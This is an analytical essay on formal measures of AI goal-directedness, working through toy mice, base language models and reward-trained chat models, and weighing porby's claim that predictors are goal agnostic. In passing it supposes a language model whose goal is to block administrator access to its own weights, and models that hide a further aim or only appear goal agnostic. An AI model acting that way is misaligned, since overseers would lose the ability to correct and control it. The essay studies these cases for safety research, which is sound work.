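**The left-going mouse** always goes left, and finds the cheese in ten trials out of twenty.

1. It gets the cheese exactly as often as a coin-flipper would, so the best β is zero and so is MEG.
2. Its moves are as regular as the reliable mouse's, and the device mixture gives them the same probability, 1/121.
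3. Ten good moves out of twenty have a probability of 1/(21 × 184,756), about one in 3.9 million, under the goal forecast.
4. The probability of agency is 121 / (121 + 3,879,876), or about 0.00003.
5. "Always left" takes 2 bits and so does the goal, so the compression score is zero.

In nats, the lengths of the three records are:

| Mouse | Coin-flipping | Device mixture | Goal, mistake rate unknown | Goal, best β |
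|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 13.86 | 4.80 | 3.04 | 0 |
| 80 per cent | 13.86 | 12.41 | 11.53 | 10.01 |
| Left-going | 13.86 | 4.80 | 15.17 | 13.86 |

MEG subtracts the last column from the coin-flipping column, while the agent-or-device test subtracts the fourth column from the third. The scores below include a second result for the left-going mouse, which uses the mouse's final position as the target variable instead of the cheese.

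| Mouse | Goal concerns | MEG (nats) | Probability of agency | Compression score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | The cheese | 13.9 | 0.85 | About 0 |
| 80 per cent | The cheese | 3.9 | 0.71 | About 0 |
| Left-going | The cheese | 0 | 0.00003 | About 0 |
| Left-going | Its own position | 13.9 | 0.85 | About 0 |

MEG and the agent-or-device test rank the mice in the same order, but MEG places the 80 per cent mouse much nearer to the left-going mouse than to the reliable one, while the test places it close to the reliable mouse. The compression score can't distinguish between any of them. Changing the goal from the cheese to the mouse's position moves the left-going mouse from the bottom to the top of both the MEG and agent-or-device scales.

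The results for the mice partly support Rajcic and Søgaard, who deny that such scores are objective. But each disagreement between the measures comes from a specific entry in the comparison above, and we can calculate how much each entry contributes.

### What the goal has to beat

The biggest differences between the measures come from their choice of goal-free description. Coin-flipping needs 13.86 nats to describe the reliable mouse's record. The device mixture needs only 4.80, because after a few trials it has learnt what the mouse does on each side. About 9 of MEG's 13.9 nats therefore reflect only that the mouse is predictable. The goal forecast's lead over the device mixture is only 1.75 nats, and it comes from having one mistake rate to learn instead of two.

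The odds that the mouse is an agent still grow with the length of the record, from 5.8 to 1 after 20 trials to 51 to 1 after 200 and 501 to 1 after 2,000, although a device with two rules reproduces its behaviour exactly. The compression score stays at zero throughout, giving no sign that a goal explains anything a two-entry table doesn't, so the two measures disagree as much as they can. I favour the compression score here, because the odds compare whether one mistake rate or two describes the mouse better, and most people would not call that a question about goals.

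Suppose a coin-flipping mouse happens to get the cheese five times out of ten on each side. MEG and the compression score are both zero. But the device mixture gives the record a probability of 1/7,683,984 and the goal forecast gives it 1/3,879,876, so the probability of agency is 0.66, hardly below the 80 per cent mouse's 0.71. Both forecasts predict the record worse than coin-flipping does, but the goal forecast loses less probability while learning that the mouse is random. The test can also give a random system a low score, as in the maze trials of Orseau and colleagues, where the random walk came out at 0.08. As with the random walk, it helps to add coin-flipping as a third possibility of equal prior weight. The probability of agency then falls to 0.19 for the coin-flipper and only to 0.66 for the 80 per cent mouse. An observer who wants the test to agree with MEG about random systems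 should include this option.

Kosoy's later version of her score compares the system with randomly drawn policies, and the result depends heavily on how they are drawn, which serves as the goal-free description. If the observer draws policies by flipping a coin for each trial, the reliable mouse scores 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, the same as its MEG score. The 80 per cent mouse scores 7.4 bits, or 5.1 nats, and the left-going mouse scores 0.8 bits. If the observer instead picks one of the four deterministic rules at random, the reliable mouse gets 2 bits, and subtracting 2 bits for its goal leaves 0.

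The Chernoff bound, a standard result in probability, explains the match with MEG. It implies that the chance of a coin-flipper getting the cheese at least 80 per cent of the time in n trials is at most e^(−0.193n), and 0.193 nats is the 80 per cent mouse's MEG score per trial. So in repeated trials like these, the random-policy score is at least as high as the MEG score, and the two become nearly equal per trial as the number of trials grows. MEG is therefore closely related to a compression score with a coin-flipping baseline. It differs from Kosoy's original definition mainly in its baseline, and much less in the difference between forecasting and programming.

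### What the goal costs

MEG does not penalise goals for their complexity. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complex utility functions as an alternative to leaving the system's actions out of the target, but a penalty alone would change the mice's scores very little because their goals are short. "Be on the left" takes 2 bits, or 1.39 nats, and subtracting that lowers the left-going mouse's score from 13.9 nats to 12.5. The goal fails under the compression score because the behaviour can be described just as briefly.

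The agent-or-device test allows goals about the mouse's own movements if the observer lists them. With "get the cheese" and "be on the left" each listed with a weight of one half, the agent mixture gives probability 1/42 to both the reliable mouse's record and the left-going mouse's. Both mice now have a probability of agency of 0.74, so the test no longer distinguishes them.

Cancelling the lead took thousands of extra goals for the triangle's straight trip to the balloon, but for the reliable mouse a list of six equally likely goals is enough if only one of them fits, which leaves a probability of 0.49. MEG would still be 13.9 nats after a search through thousands of goals.

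### What counts as trying and failing

With two moves and equal stakes on both sides, the epsilon-greedy and soft-optimal models describe the same mice, because in both models the mouse makes the better move with some fixed probability. The difference in the table for the 80 per cent mouse, 11.53 nats against 10.01, arises only because that probability is not known beforehand.

The measures disagree when the stakes differ. Suppose the cheese on the right is worth twice as much as the cheese on the left, and missing it is twice as bad. A soft-optimal mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time on the left will succeed 94 per cent of the time on the right, while an epsilon-greedy mouse succeeds equally often on both sides. This mismatch between soft-optimal and epsilon-greedy behaviour may also have lowered the known-utility scores in CliffWorld.

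MEG for getting the cheese is the same for the 80 per cent mouse and a lopsided one that succeeds ten times out of ten on the left and six times out of ten on the right. The device mixture, which has a separate mistake rate for each side, gives the lopsided mouse's record a probability of 1/25,410, and the goal forecast gives it 1/101,745, as before. The probability of agency is 0.20, compared with 0.71 for the 80 per cent mouse. I think the test detects a difference that MEG misses when getting the cheese is the only target, because a mouse that is much better on one side is acting partly out of habit.

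The compression score doesn't predict mistakes, so their pattern doesn't affect it. Any program that does at least as well as the 80 per cent mouse lowers the mouse's score, including a perfect one. The mouse's particular errors would add about 12 bits to an exact description of its record but nothing to its score. This seems right, because a system shouldn't get credit for errors that are hard to describe. The disadvantage is that an incompetent system can't score well, however strongly it pursues its goal.

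### Where all three should agree

The measures agree when a complicated policy serves a goal with a short description. The safe in the previous section, which opens with a 200-bit code, is a convenient example because its compression score is already worked out. Suppose a machine enters the right code on the first attempt.

- MEG for opening the safe is 200 ln 2 = 138.6 nats, the maximum, because only one sequence of digits works.
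- A device mixture with one rule for each digit position meets 200 new contexts and can only guess in each, so it also needs 138.6 nats. The goal forecast needs ln 201 = 5.3. The lead is 133 nats, and the probability of agency is 1 for every practical purpose.
- The compression score is 130 bits, or 90 nats, once computation time counts.

Several things have to hold at once for this agreement, and the safe makes it easy to remove them one at a time.

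If the code consists of 200 zeros, the policy is simple and the compression score drops sharply, because "keep pressing zero" takes only a few bits to describe. MEG remains at 138.6 nats, because coin flips are as unlikely to produce 200 zeros as any other sequence of that length. The agent-or-device test still favors an agent if the devices on its list have a separate rule for each position. But if the list contains only devices with a single rule for all positions, the probability of agency falls to 0.5, because such a device gives the record the same probability as the goal forecast does.

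If the 200 digits are arbitrary and open nothing, the only goal that predicts them is "enter these digits", which takes about 200 bits to write. MEG is still 138.6 nats if the observer includes the digits among the target variables, but zero if the target is the safe. The compression score is about zero. In the Bayesian test, a prior that halves a goal's weight for every extra bit cancels the goal's advantage, leaving the probability of agency at about 0.005.

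If the machine often presses the wrong digit, it never opens the safe, and both MEG for that goal and the compression score fall to about zero. The test compares digits one by one, so it could still show that the machine presses the right digit far more often than chance. The measures therefore agree only if the system is also competent enough for its results to reflect its goal.

Even if all three scores are high, they don't show how the system produced its behaviour. A tape recorder playing back the code to a safe would get the same three scores as a machine that worked out the code itself. We could tell them apart only by changing the code, just as we move the cheese to test the clockwork mouse.

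The three measures can also mislead when they agree on a low score. Suppose an average chess player loses every game to a grandmaster. If the grandmaster wins whatever the player does, no move affects the result, so MEG for winning is zero, the goal forecast in the agent-or-device test doesn't favor any move, and a program that makes any legal move does as well as the player. Yet anyone watching can see that the player is trying to win. The player's moves make sense if they believe the opponent might slip, though that belief is false here. Kosoy's definition allows the observer to attribute such a belief, with a penalty. With MEG, the observer would have to score the same player against weaker opponents, where good moves affect the result.

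AlphaGo's policy network nearly meets the conditions for a high score on all three measures. Its goal has a short description, it wins, and positions in Go rarely repeat, so a table of reactions has almost nothing to learn from. Suppose it has 200 legal moves in each position, a stronger program names one as best, and the network chooses that move half the time. The goal forecast then saves about 1.96 nats per move relative to uniform guessing, or about 194 nats over 100 moves after subtracting the loss from learning the mistake rate. A device mixture built from tables would do no better than uniform guessing. But if the mixture also included other neural networks that had learnt from human games, some of them would predict the network's moves well without referring to winning, and the goal forecast's lead could shrink or disappear. The test would then disagree with MEG, which always uses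 uniform choice as its baseline.

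## How does a base model score?

Nobody appears to have published a score for a base model on any of the three measures. The nearest figures are in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025), which tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on tasks that require gathering information, mental effort and carrying out a plan. It measured how fully each model used the abilities it has, and most models fell short of full use. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* credits this work with showing that goal-directedness in this sense differs from performance and carries over between tasks.

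That method needs a model that attempts the task it is given. A base model may continue a written task with a second task, because exam papers list one task after another, and a low score would then reflect the format of exam papers.

The scores below are calculated for an invented base model with round numbers. It has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its next-token predictions have an average entropy of 2 nats, and its most probable token comes up half the time.

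### Actions, environment and targets

Before calculating a score, an observer has to choose what counts as an action. For a language model, it could be the probability distribution over next tokens, the next token itself, a whole message, or a *tool call*, which is a request for another program to do something, such as run a search.

MEG is the same whether we treat each token or the whole message as one action, provided the model receives no input between its tokens. In that case, a soft-optimal policy that plans token by token gives every message the same probability as one that picks the whole message at once. Uniform guessing also gives the same probabilities either way. For a message of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the maximum MEG is 100 × ln 50,000 = 1,082 nats in both cases.

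A tool call is a much coarser action. If the model can call any of five tools and the observer records only which one it calls, the maximum is ln 5 = 1.61 nats, and the wording of the request doesn't affect the score. If the action is the distribution itself, the maximum depends on how finely the observer rounds. MEG requires a finite set of options, and rounding the distributions to an ever finer finite list raises the maximum without limit.

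A model's environment differs between training and use. In training, the next input comes from the document whatever the model predicted, so a prediction affects only the model's own weights, through the training update. In use, each token the model produces becomes part of its next input, so the environment includes at least the growing text, and also the reader or the computer if the text reaches one. Rajcic and Søgaard compare the mouse in its grid to a language model on a server, whose goal might be to block administrator access to its own weights.

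The targets can be features of the text, the reader or the wider world. They may or may not include the context the model is continuing, and much of the argument about predictors depends on whether they do.

### The log-likelihood goal

Suppose a token's utility is the logarithm of the probability p that it comes next in the training text, given the context so far. The soft-optimal policy for this utility follows in three steps.

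1. A soft-optimal policy gives each token a probability proportional to exp(β × its value).
2. With β = 1 and no thought for later tokens, this is exp(ln p) = p. These numbers already add up to 1, so the policy picks each token with probability p.
3. A policy that plans ahead also counts the value of the context that each token leads to. With β = 1 the soft value of a context at the last step is ln Σ p = ln 1 = 0, and working backwards gives zero at every earlier step too. The future adds nothing, and step 2 holds for the whole document.

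A base model that had learnt the training text perfectly would therefore be exactly the soft-optimal policy for this utility, with a rationality parameter of 1. The forecast and the policy are identical, so the forecast's average log-probability is minus the policy's entropy. MEG per token is then

MEG = ln V − H

where V is the size of the vocabulary and H is the entropy. The invented model scores 10.82 − 2 = 8.82 nats per token, or 82 per cent of the maximum. Five tokens bring it to 44 nats, more than the best policy in CliffWorld earned in a whole episode.

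A real model doesn't match the training text perfectly. If the observer uses the model's own probabilities as p, the match is exact by construction. If the observer uses the true frequencies as p, the forecast is slightly wrong and the score falls a little below ln V − H.

Step 3 works only for β = 1. Suppose two tokens are equally probable, and that the first leads to a context with only one possible continuation, while the second leads to a coin flip. With β = 2, those contexts have soft values of 0 and −0.35. A policy that plans ahead therefore favours the more predictable text and picks the first token 67 per cent of the time, while the base model picks each token half the time.

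The high score of 8.82 is almost no evidence that the base model is goal-directed, because using any policy's own log-probabilities as the utility function reproduces that policy. With such a utility, MEG always equals ln V − H, so it measures only how predictable the output is. A program that prints "the" forever has zero entropy and scores 10.82 nats per token, higher than the base model.

MacDermott and colleagues warn against scoring a language model on its own text. They base this warning on policies without randomness, and the formula extends it to policies that choose at random.

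An untrained base model spreads its probability almost evenly across tokens, so its *loss*, the average of minus the log-probability it gives to the token that comes next, starts near 10.8 nats. If the trained model's probabilities are accurate, its loss equals its entropy, 2 nats. The score of 8.8 nats is then the amount by which training reduced the loss, which the developers could already find in their training records.

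A penalty for complicated utility functions would keep the score negative at first. The log-likelihood utility contains the whole distribution of the training text, and the best available description of that distribution is the model itself. Seven billion weights of 16 bits each come to 112 billion bits, or about 78 billion nats. At a gain of 8.82 nats per token, the score would turn positive after about 8.8 billion tokens, even though the utility function would still be a copy of the model.

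### Outcomes beyond the text

If the output goes into a file that nobody opens, MEG is zero for every target outside the text, such as the rent, the reader's opinions or access to a server, because the model's choices can't affect any of them. MEG would still be zero if the model had goals concerning all three.

Once somebody reads the text, the score depends heavily on what the observer counts as an action. In the landlord's letter example, suppose a tenant pays 60 per cent of the time after a threat and 40 per cent after anything else. The base model writes a threat in 70 per cent of its letters because 70 per cent of letters with this opening contain one. An observer who treats the choice between a threat and a polite reminder as a single decision gets a MEG of ln 2 − 0.61 = 0.08 nats for the goal of getting the rent.

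Treating every token as an action gives a very different score for the same letters. Almost no string of 300 uniformly random tokens is a readable threat. If readable threats are as rare among such strings as the model's entropy implies, picking one out takes about 300 × 8.82 = 2,650 nats. The most random policy that collects the rent as often as the model does must still write a threat 70 per cent of the time, so MEG is about 0.7 × 2,650, or 1,850 nats.

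Nearly all of this second score comes from the letter being in English. The model would get a similarly large score for any outcome that a readable letter makes more likely, such as the tenant understanding that the rent is late. Token-level MEG can therefore be very large for a goal about the world while giving little information about that goal. The coarse version of the decision is more informative because both options are readable, but the observer had to decide in advance which kinds of letter to distinguish.

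One could instead replace uniform guessing with a null model that writes ordinary English. For a base model, the obvious candidate is the base model itself, but no goal can predict a system better than the system's own probabilities do. This difficulty arises directly in the agent-or-device test, because the observer can include such a predictor in the list of devices.

### Agent or device?

In their trials, Orseau and colleagues give the agent forecast the map of the maze without penalizing its score for that information. For a base model with the goal "predict the text", the distribution of text corresponds to the map, so the result depends on whether the agent description is also given that distribution without a penalty.

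Suppose a base model picks its most probable token half the time, and that token counts as the best action. The epsilon-greedy rule spreads the other half of its probability evenly over the remaining 49,999 tokens, which poorly describes how a base model picks its less likely tokens. For a record of 1,000 tokens, the formula gives the goal forecast a log loss of 6,106 nats.

| Devices on the list | How the agent description handles the choice of token | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) | Probability of agency |
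|---|---|---|---|---|
| The base model itself | Epsilon-greedy | 2,000 | 6,106 | 0 |
| Tables that see only the previous token | Epsilon-greedy | Over 10,000 | 6,106 | 1 |
| The base model itself | Soft-optimal, β = 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.5 |

The tables do badly because they learn by the counting rule from the maze. That rule adds the number of options to every denominator, so with 50,000 options the tables learn almost nothing from a thousand tokens. The third row replaces the original error model with the soft-optimal one, which makes the two descriptions give the same forecast.

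The same text from the same model therefore scores as certainly a device, certainly an agent, or a tie. A longer record would make the first two answers more extreme but would not help the observer choose among the three.

Counting description length changes the scores again. If the total includes the device's 78 billion nats of weights but not the agent's text distribution, the epsilon-greedy agent stays ahead for about 19 billion tokens and then falls behind for good. If the total includes both, "it predicts text" takes as many nats as the weights plus a few words, and the soft-optimal agent scores the same as the device except for those words. As with the thermostat, the two descriptions are almost equal in length.

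Orseau and colleagues also allow for an agent that is uncertain about its environment. The agent starts with a mixture of possible environments and updates it by Bayes' rule as it makes observations. This suits a base model better than a fixed distribution does, since the first lines of a document narrow down what kind of document it is. But someone still has to specify the mixture, which for a base model would be a catalogue of all the sources of human writing and their habits. That catalogue is most of what the model knows, so it remains an open question whether the score should count the catalogue's complexity as part of the agent's description.

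McGregor and colleagues note that the test requires classes of agents and non-agents that are already well defined. In the maze, the 24 contexts and four balloons supply these classes, and a reader can judge whether they are sensible. Researchers have no agreed classes for text predictors, so a base model's probability of agency would depend mostly on how the person running the test defined them.

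### Prediction as the goal in Kosoy's definition

Kosoy's score depends on the shortest program that performs at least as well as the system. For prediction, the measure of performance depends on whether the action is a token or a forecast.

For tokens, with the same log-likelihood utility, a program that prints one line over and over soon does better than the base model. Once a document has repeated a line a hundred times, the next repetition is almost certain, so each further token adds close to zero utility, while the base model's tokens add −2 on average. If later tokens count for nearly as much as early ones, a program of a few hundred bits matches or beats the base model, so the base model can't have a positive score for this goal.

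A system that maximized the probability of its text would write repetitive nonsense. The base model counts as goal-directed under MEG only because β = 1 is one of the competence levels the measure allows.

The action can also be the whole forecast, with a reward that rises with the probability the forecast gave to the token that follows. The reward is adjusted to lie between 0 and 1, as the definition requires. This goal is short to write down, and presumably no short program forecasts human text as well as a large model does, so the score could be high. It can't exceed the model's length, which is 112 billion bits in the example.

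How much of that length counts toward the model's score depends on the penalty for the beliefs the observer attributes to it, which here are the distribution of text. Under Kosoy's definition as written, the observer can mix the text distribution with a one-quarter share of the Solomonoff prior, which limits the penalty to 2 bits, as with the patternless table of moves. The model could then score billions of bits, but so could any system that stores a great deal of information and gets credit for using it. If the penalty is instead the length of the program that computes the text distribution, the score falls to about zero, because that program is nearly the same as the model's own.

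Counting computation time could also raise a predictor's score, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a page gives the product of two large primes and then the primes themselves. The writer only had to multiply, but a predictor that has seen the product must factor it, which is hard even if it knows exactly how the page was produced. A predictor that managed this would score well above zero. A base model that guesses the digits would get no such credit, since a short, fast program can guess just as well.

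### The claim that predictors are goal agnostic

The most developed argument that base models have no goals about the world comes from porby, who writes on the discussion site LessWrong. In *FAQ*, a long post in question-and-answer form, porby calls a system *goal agnostic* if it meets two conditions:

- A random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimiser whose preferences about the world resist correction.
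- Nobody can describe the system as having unconditional preferences about the state of the world outside it. Its best description is an agent whose utility function concerns only the mapping from inputs to outputs.

Such a system still has a utility function. In the comments under *FAQ*, porby says that an ideal predictor maximises one and may well be a strong optimiser, but that the function doesn't directly concern anything outside the system. A base model's high MEG for its own text is consistent with this view but isn't evidence for it. Porby agrees that every agent can be described by some conditional utility function, so having one doesn't show that a system is goal agnostic. Porby's criterion is that a system is at least weakly goal agnostic if no unconditional preference about the world can describe it.

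MEG can distinguish conditional from unconditional preferences through its target variables. In porby's example, a model predicts one player of chess and another of antichess, a variant in which players try to lose their pieces. Suppose that in both games the model often chooses between keeping a piece and giving it away, that it picks the better move for the current game 90 per cent of the time, and that the two games come up equally often. With the pieces as the only target, the model keeps a piece half the time, and its score is zero. If the targets also include which game it is playing, the score is 0.37 nats per choice. On porby's account, a broad predictor should show this pattern everywhere, scoring zero when the targets leave out the context.

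The argument that training produces a goal-agnostic system has two parts. First, the training data is broad. A predictor of a single chess player could share that player's preferences about the board, and porby concedes that a predictor trained to match one human perfectly wouldn't be goal agnostic. Each further agent in the training text reduces the set of preferences that all of them share, and adding computer programs, data logs and much else should leave none. Second, if an antichess preference affects the prediction of an ordinary chess game, the prediction gets worse and training reduces that effect.

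The other part concerns a model that *wants* to predict well, and so would try to make its later predictions easier. Its only means is to bias an earlier token. The example with two equally probable tokens shows what this costs. If the model shifts from even odds to 67 per cent for the token that leads to predictable text, its average loss on that token rises by 0.06 nats. Nothing pays it back, because in training the next input comes from the document and not from the model's choice. porby contrasts this with a reward for the number of correct predictions over a whole episode, which would allow such steering. (Rewards of that kind come in when developers turn a base model into an assistant.)

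This second argument is stronger because it follows from how developers calculate the loss. The first depends on what a network finds easiest to learn, and shared preferences need not vanish altogether. Suppose most of the training text gets everyday facts right, and the model states such a fact correctly 80 per cent of the time when it could have stated the opposite. If the target is for the reader to hold a true belief, the model scores up to 0.19 nats per statement, as much as the mouse that finds the cheese four times in five. porby allows for something similar with values that every human shares, and wouldn't count that predictor as strictly goal agnostic, but doesn't see this as a problem. A small positive MEG for some outcome in the world would therefore not refute the claim in any way that matters to porby.

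porby offers no proof, and puts about 90 per cent on reality landing closer to these expectations than to a sceptic's, given the path that AI development seems most likely to take. On porby's view, small experiments can't show that future models are goal agnostic, while evidence that they aren't would be a large update.

### Why a low score is weak evidence

The published measures are poorly suited to showing that no utility function about the world predicts a base model's behaviour. That would require an upper bound on MEG over all targets and all functions of them. Searching for an unknown goal gives only a lower bound, which was too low even in CliffWorld. MEG is certain to be zero only where the model can affect nothing, and a zero there is uninformative. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as measuring the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and caution that a lack of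 evidence need not mean a lack of goals.

Averaging hides rare behaviour. porby describes a machine that does nothing when its switch is in one position and tries to bring about the worst possible outcomes when it is in the other. porby compares a language model's prompt to a switch with 10^500 positions, only one of them bad. MEG averages over the situations that the policy encounters. Even if the bad position scored a million nats, it would not detectably change the average, so an observer who reports only the average can't tell a model with the bad position from one without it. porby finds this rarity reassuring because nobody would reach the position by accident, but stresses that someone could look for it on purpose.

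Direct sampling is little better as a test of porby's first condition. If a million random samples contain no dangerous optimiser, that gives 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3 in a million. By "negligible", porby means a probability closer to that of guessing a block of text from its cryptographic hash, which is too low to check with any feasible number of samples.

The description-length measures come closest to the wording of the claim, because porby adds in a footnote that the conditional utility function should be one of the *simplest* ways to describe the system. Nobody has compared descriptions of a real model in this way. The comparison would also be hard to make reliably, because "predict the text, for the sake of some further aim" is only slightly longer than "predict the text". A system with a further aim that never had occasion to act on it would produce the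 same text as one without, and MEG would give both the same score. porby doubts that training could produce such a system, since training would correct a stray goal long before the system became capable of hiding it. If that is right, the reason to believe that a base model has no hidden aim is how it was trained, and a low score adds little.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that when a formal model can't measure goal-directedness, this may be evidence that the modelling framework is inadequate, but it isn't evidence that goal-directedness is absent. The framework's weakest assumption for base models is that one fixed list of outcomes matters in every context, since the text they continue comes from writers who wanted different things.

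A commenter asked porby how an observer could tell a goal-agnostic system from one that only wants to look goal agnostic, when both do as they are asked. porby answered that a system that behaves in a goal-agnostic way in all circumstances is goal agnostic, however it manages this. This keeps the claim about behaviour, so the scores could in principle provide evidence about it, but "all circumstances" includes those in which nobody has yet run the model.

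## How does a chat model score?

Developers make a chat model by training a base model further, so the base model is its natural null model. A base model is hard to score because the only good goal-free account of its text is the model itself. For a chat model, an observer can measure how far the policy has moved from the base model and check whether a goal predicts the direction of the move.

### What reward training does to the probabilities

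Developers usually first train a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two texts a person would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that it writes texts with high predicted reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that if developers pursue the reward alone, the best policy puts all its probability on the single text with the highest reward. Researchers have seen milder forms of this collapse in translation, summarisation and story writing, where reward-trained models became less fluent and more repetitive. A fully collapsed model would get the maximum MEG for its reward, because only one text is best and the model always writes it.

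To prevent the collapse, developers charge the policy π for leaving the base model. Training then tries to maximise

E_π[reward] − λ × D(π ‖ base)

Here D is the relative entropy between the trained model and the base model, averaged over the trained model's own texts. The number λ is the price of one nat of departure. (Korbak and colleagues write β for λ, but β is already the rationality parameter.) The policy that maximises this is

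π*(text) = base(text) × exp(reward(text)/λ) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short.

1. Taking logarithms of the formula gives reward = λ × (ln π* − ln base + ln Z).
2. Putting this into the objective cancels the base model's log-probabilities and leaves λ ln Z − λ × D(π ‖ π*).
3. Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*.

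A perfectly trained chat model is a soft-optimal policy, which gives each text a probability proportional to exp(β × utility), where β = 1/λ and utility is reward + λ × ln base(text). It therefore fits MEG's model of an agent exactly. Its utility function has two parts, the reward and the log-likelihood goal that fits a base model. A high λ leaves the model mostly a predictor of text, while a low λ lets the reward dominate.

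Real training only approximates the formula. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), adding an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from the base model. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge a further gap between training and the formula. Another team found that average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of D throughout training, but they have not yet explained why. The formula predicts this for small departures from the base model, where the gain in reward is close to the square root of 2 × D × (the variance of the reward under the base model). It is still unclear why the pattern continued at larger departures.

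### Hedge or answer

Suppose that a base model, when asked a question, hedges with probability 0.9 and answers with probability 0.1. Raters like answers, so answering earns a reward of 1 and hedging earns 0. With λ = 0.25, the formula multiplies the probability of answering by exp(1/0.25) = 54.6 and leaves the probability of hedging unchanged. The new weights are 5.46 and 0.9, so the trained model answers with probability 5.46/6.36 = 0.86. Answering every time would earn more reward, but the penalty would increase by more than the reward, so the objective would fall from 0.46, its maximum, to 0.42.

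The table shows the policies that other values of λ produce, with two scores for each. The first is MEG for the goal of answering, measured against uniform choice between the two replies. The second is D, the change from the base model.

| λ | Probability of answering | MEG (nats) | Change from the base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
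| 0.455 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 1.58 |
| No penalty | 1.00 | 0.69 | 2.30 |

In the MEG column, training with λ = 0.25 lowers the model's goal-directedness towards answering from 0.37 to 0.29, although the trained model answers more than eight times as often. This happens because MEG ignores sign, and the base model reliably avoided answering. The signed version that MacDermott and colleagues mention orders the models correctly, with −0.37 for the base model and +0.29 for the chat model. At λ = 0.455, where the trained model answers exactly half the time, both versions give zero, even though training changed the policy a lot.

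Replacing uniform guessing with the base model as the baseline avoids this. The forecasts become the policies base(text) × exp(β × utility)/Z, for every value of β, and the score is the best forecast's lead over the base model. For a policy that follows the training formula, the lead equals D, which is 1.58 nats per reply at λ = 0.25. For any other policy, it is the smallest departure from the base model that could produce the same average reward. This measure differs from MEG, and it still needs a sign, because a model that moved from 90 per cent hedging to 99 per cent would get a positive score of 0.07 for the goal of answering, despite having moved away from that goal.

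With this null model, the score also depends much less on whether the observer counts every token as an action. In the landlord's letter, counting every token raised MEG for collecting the rent from 0.08 to about 1,850 nats. Here the change is 1.58 nats whether the observer records only "answer" or "hedge", or every token of the reply. The reward is the same for every wording of an answer, so the formula multiplies the probabilities of all the wordings by the same factor. Their relative probabilities stay as they were in the base model, which already accounts for the English.

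The score does not show which goal the model has. If every answer in this setting is longer than fifty words and every hedge is shorter, the goal "write more than fifty words" also scores 1.58. An observer could distinguish the two goals by asking questions with one-word answers. The reward is also an uncertain guide to what people want, because it comes from raters who disagree. In two studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, raters agreed on only 68 and 72 per cent of comparisons.

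### A goal or a filter?

A system with no goal about answering could produce the same replies. Suppose a program's rule is a device description: it reads the base model's drafts, passes every answer, and discards 98.2 per cent of the hedges at random. Out of 1,000 drafts, 100 answers and about 16 hedges reach the user, so 86 per cent of the replies are answers, as with the trained model.

Korbak and colleagues treat filtering and reward training as two ways of reaching the same target. In their view the base model is a prior, the reward is evidence, and the trained model is an approximate posterior, so reward training is more like applying Bayes' rule than teaching an agent to win. They point out that reward training degenerates without the penalty, while methods that only move the model towards a target distribution, without maximising a reward, work well. This is a good argument about why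 the recipe works, but it doesn't settle whether the model is goal-directed, because the same formula describes both an agent with β = 4 and a predictor of texts that raters would like.

The result of the agent-or-device test depends heavily on which devices are on the list. For example, if 17 of 20 replies are answers, the agent forecast with the goal "answer" and an unknown mistake rate gives the record a probability of 1/23,940, a log loss of 10.1 nats. If the only device on the list is the base model, its loss is 39.5 nats and the probability of agency is practically 1. If the device is a rule that answers at some unknown fixed rate, its forecast is identical to the agent's and the probability is 0.5. If the device is the chat model itself, its loss is 8.5 nats and the probability falls to 0.16. A result of "agent" against the base model means only that the base model no longer predicts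 the replies well, which anyone who knew about the reward training would expect.

Description length gives a more useful comparison. An observer who already has the base model can describe the chat model by adding a reward function and a value of λ. If the reward function "answer, don't hedge" takes 50 bits (35 nats) to write and shortens the description of each reply by 1.58 nats, it makes up for its own length after 22 replies. A real reward model is a large network, and one with seven billion 16-bit weights would need about 49 billion such replies, unless most of what it rewards fits into a much shorter statement. Researchers could test on real models whether a short statement of goals captures most of what training changed, but nobody appears to have published the result.

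### Using the abilities it has

The published experiments on chat models measure other things under similar names. The one with the most explicit definition is *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, which treats goal-directedness as the use a model makes of its abilities when someone gives it a goal:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the model's average return on the task, R₀ is the return from choosing actions uniformly at random, and R_c is the best return available to any policy with the model's level of ability. A score of 1 means the model uses its abilities fully, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative score means it does worse. A score above 1 would show that the researchers had misjudged its abilities.

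The 80 per cent mouse shows how GD differs from MEG. The mouse's expected utility is 0.6, and a random mouse's is 0. If the mouse can see the cheese perfectly, R_c is 1 and GD is 0.6. If its eyesight is so poor that no policy could succeed more than 80 per cent of the time, R_c is 0.6 and GD is 1. MEG is 0.19 nats in both cases. GD changes because it divides by what the system could have achieved. GD is also negative when a system does worse than random. If we assume that both models in the hedging example could always have answered, the base model has a GD of −0.8 for answering and the chat model 0.72.

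Estimating R_c is the hard part. Everitt and colleagues use a simulated table of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and four tasks that break into smaller ones:

- **Information Gathering.** The model builds the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10 per cent of the height.
- **Cognitive Effort.** The model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible.
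- **Plan and Execute.** The model also has to build the towers, while 20 per cent of its actions turn into random ones and 20 per cent of the replies it receives include a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
- **Combined Task.** The model does all of this without knowing the heights.

Each model does the smaller tasks separately: estimating one block's height, listing possible arrangements, calculating a tower's height, picking the best arrangement from a list, and building a given arrangement. A simulation then combines the results. For Information Gathering, it adds errors from the model's height estimates to the true heights, picks the two blocks that seem tallest, and records the height of the tower they make. The average over 10,000 runs is the estimate of R_c.

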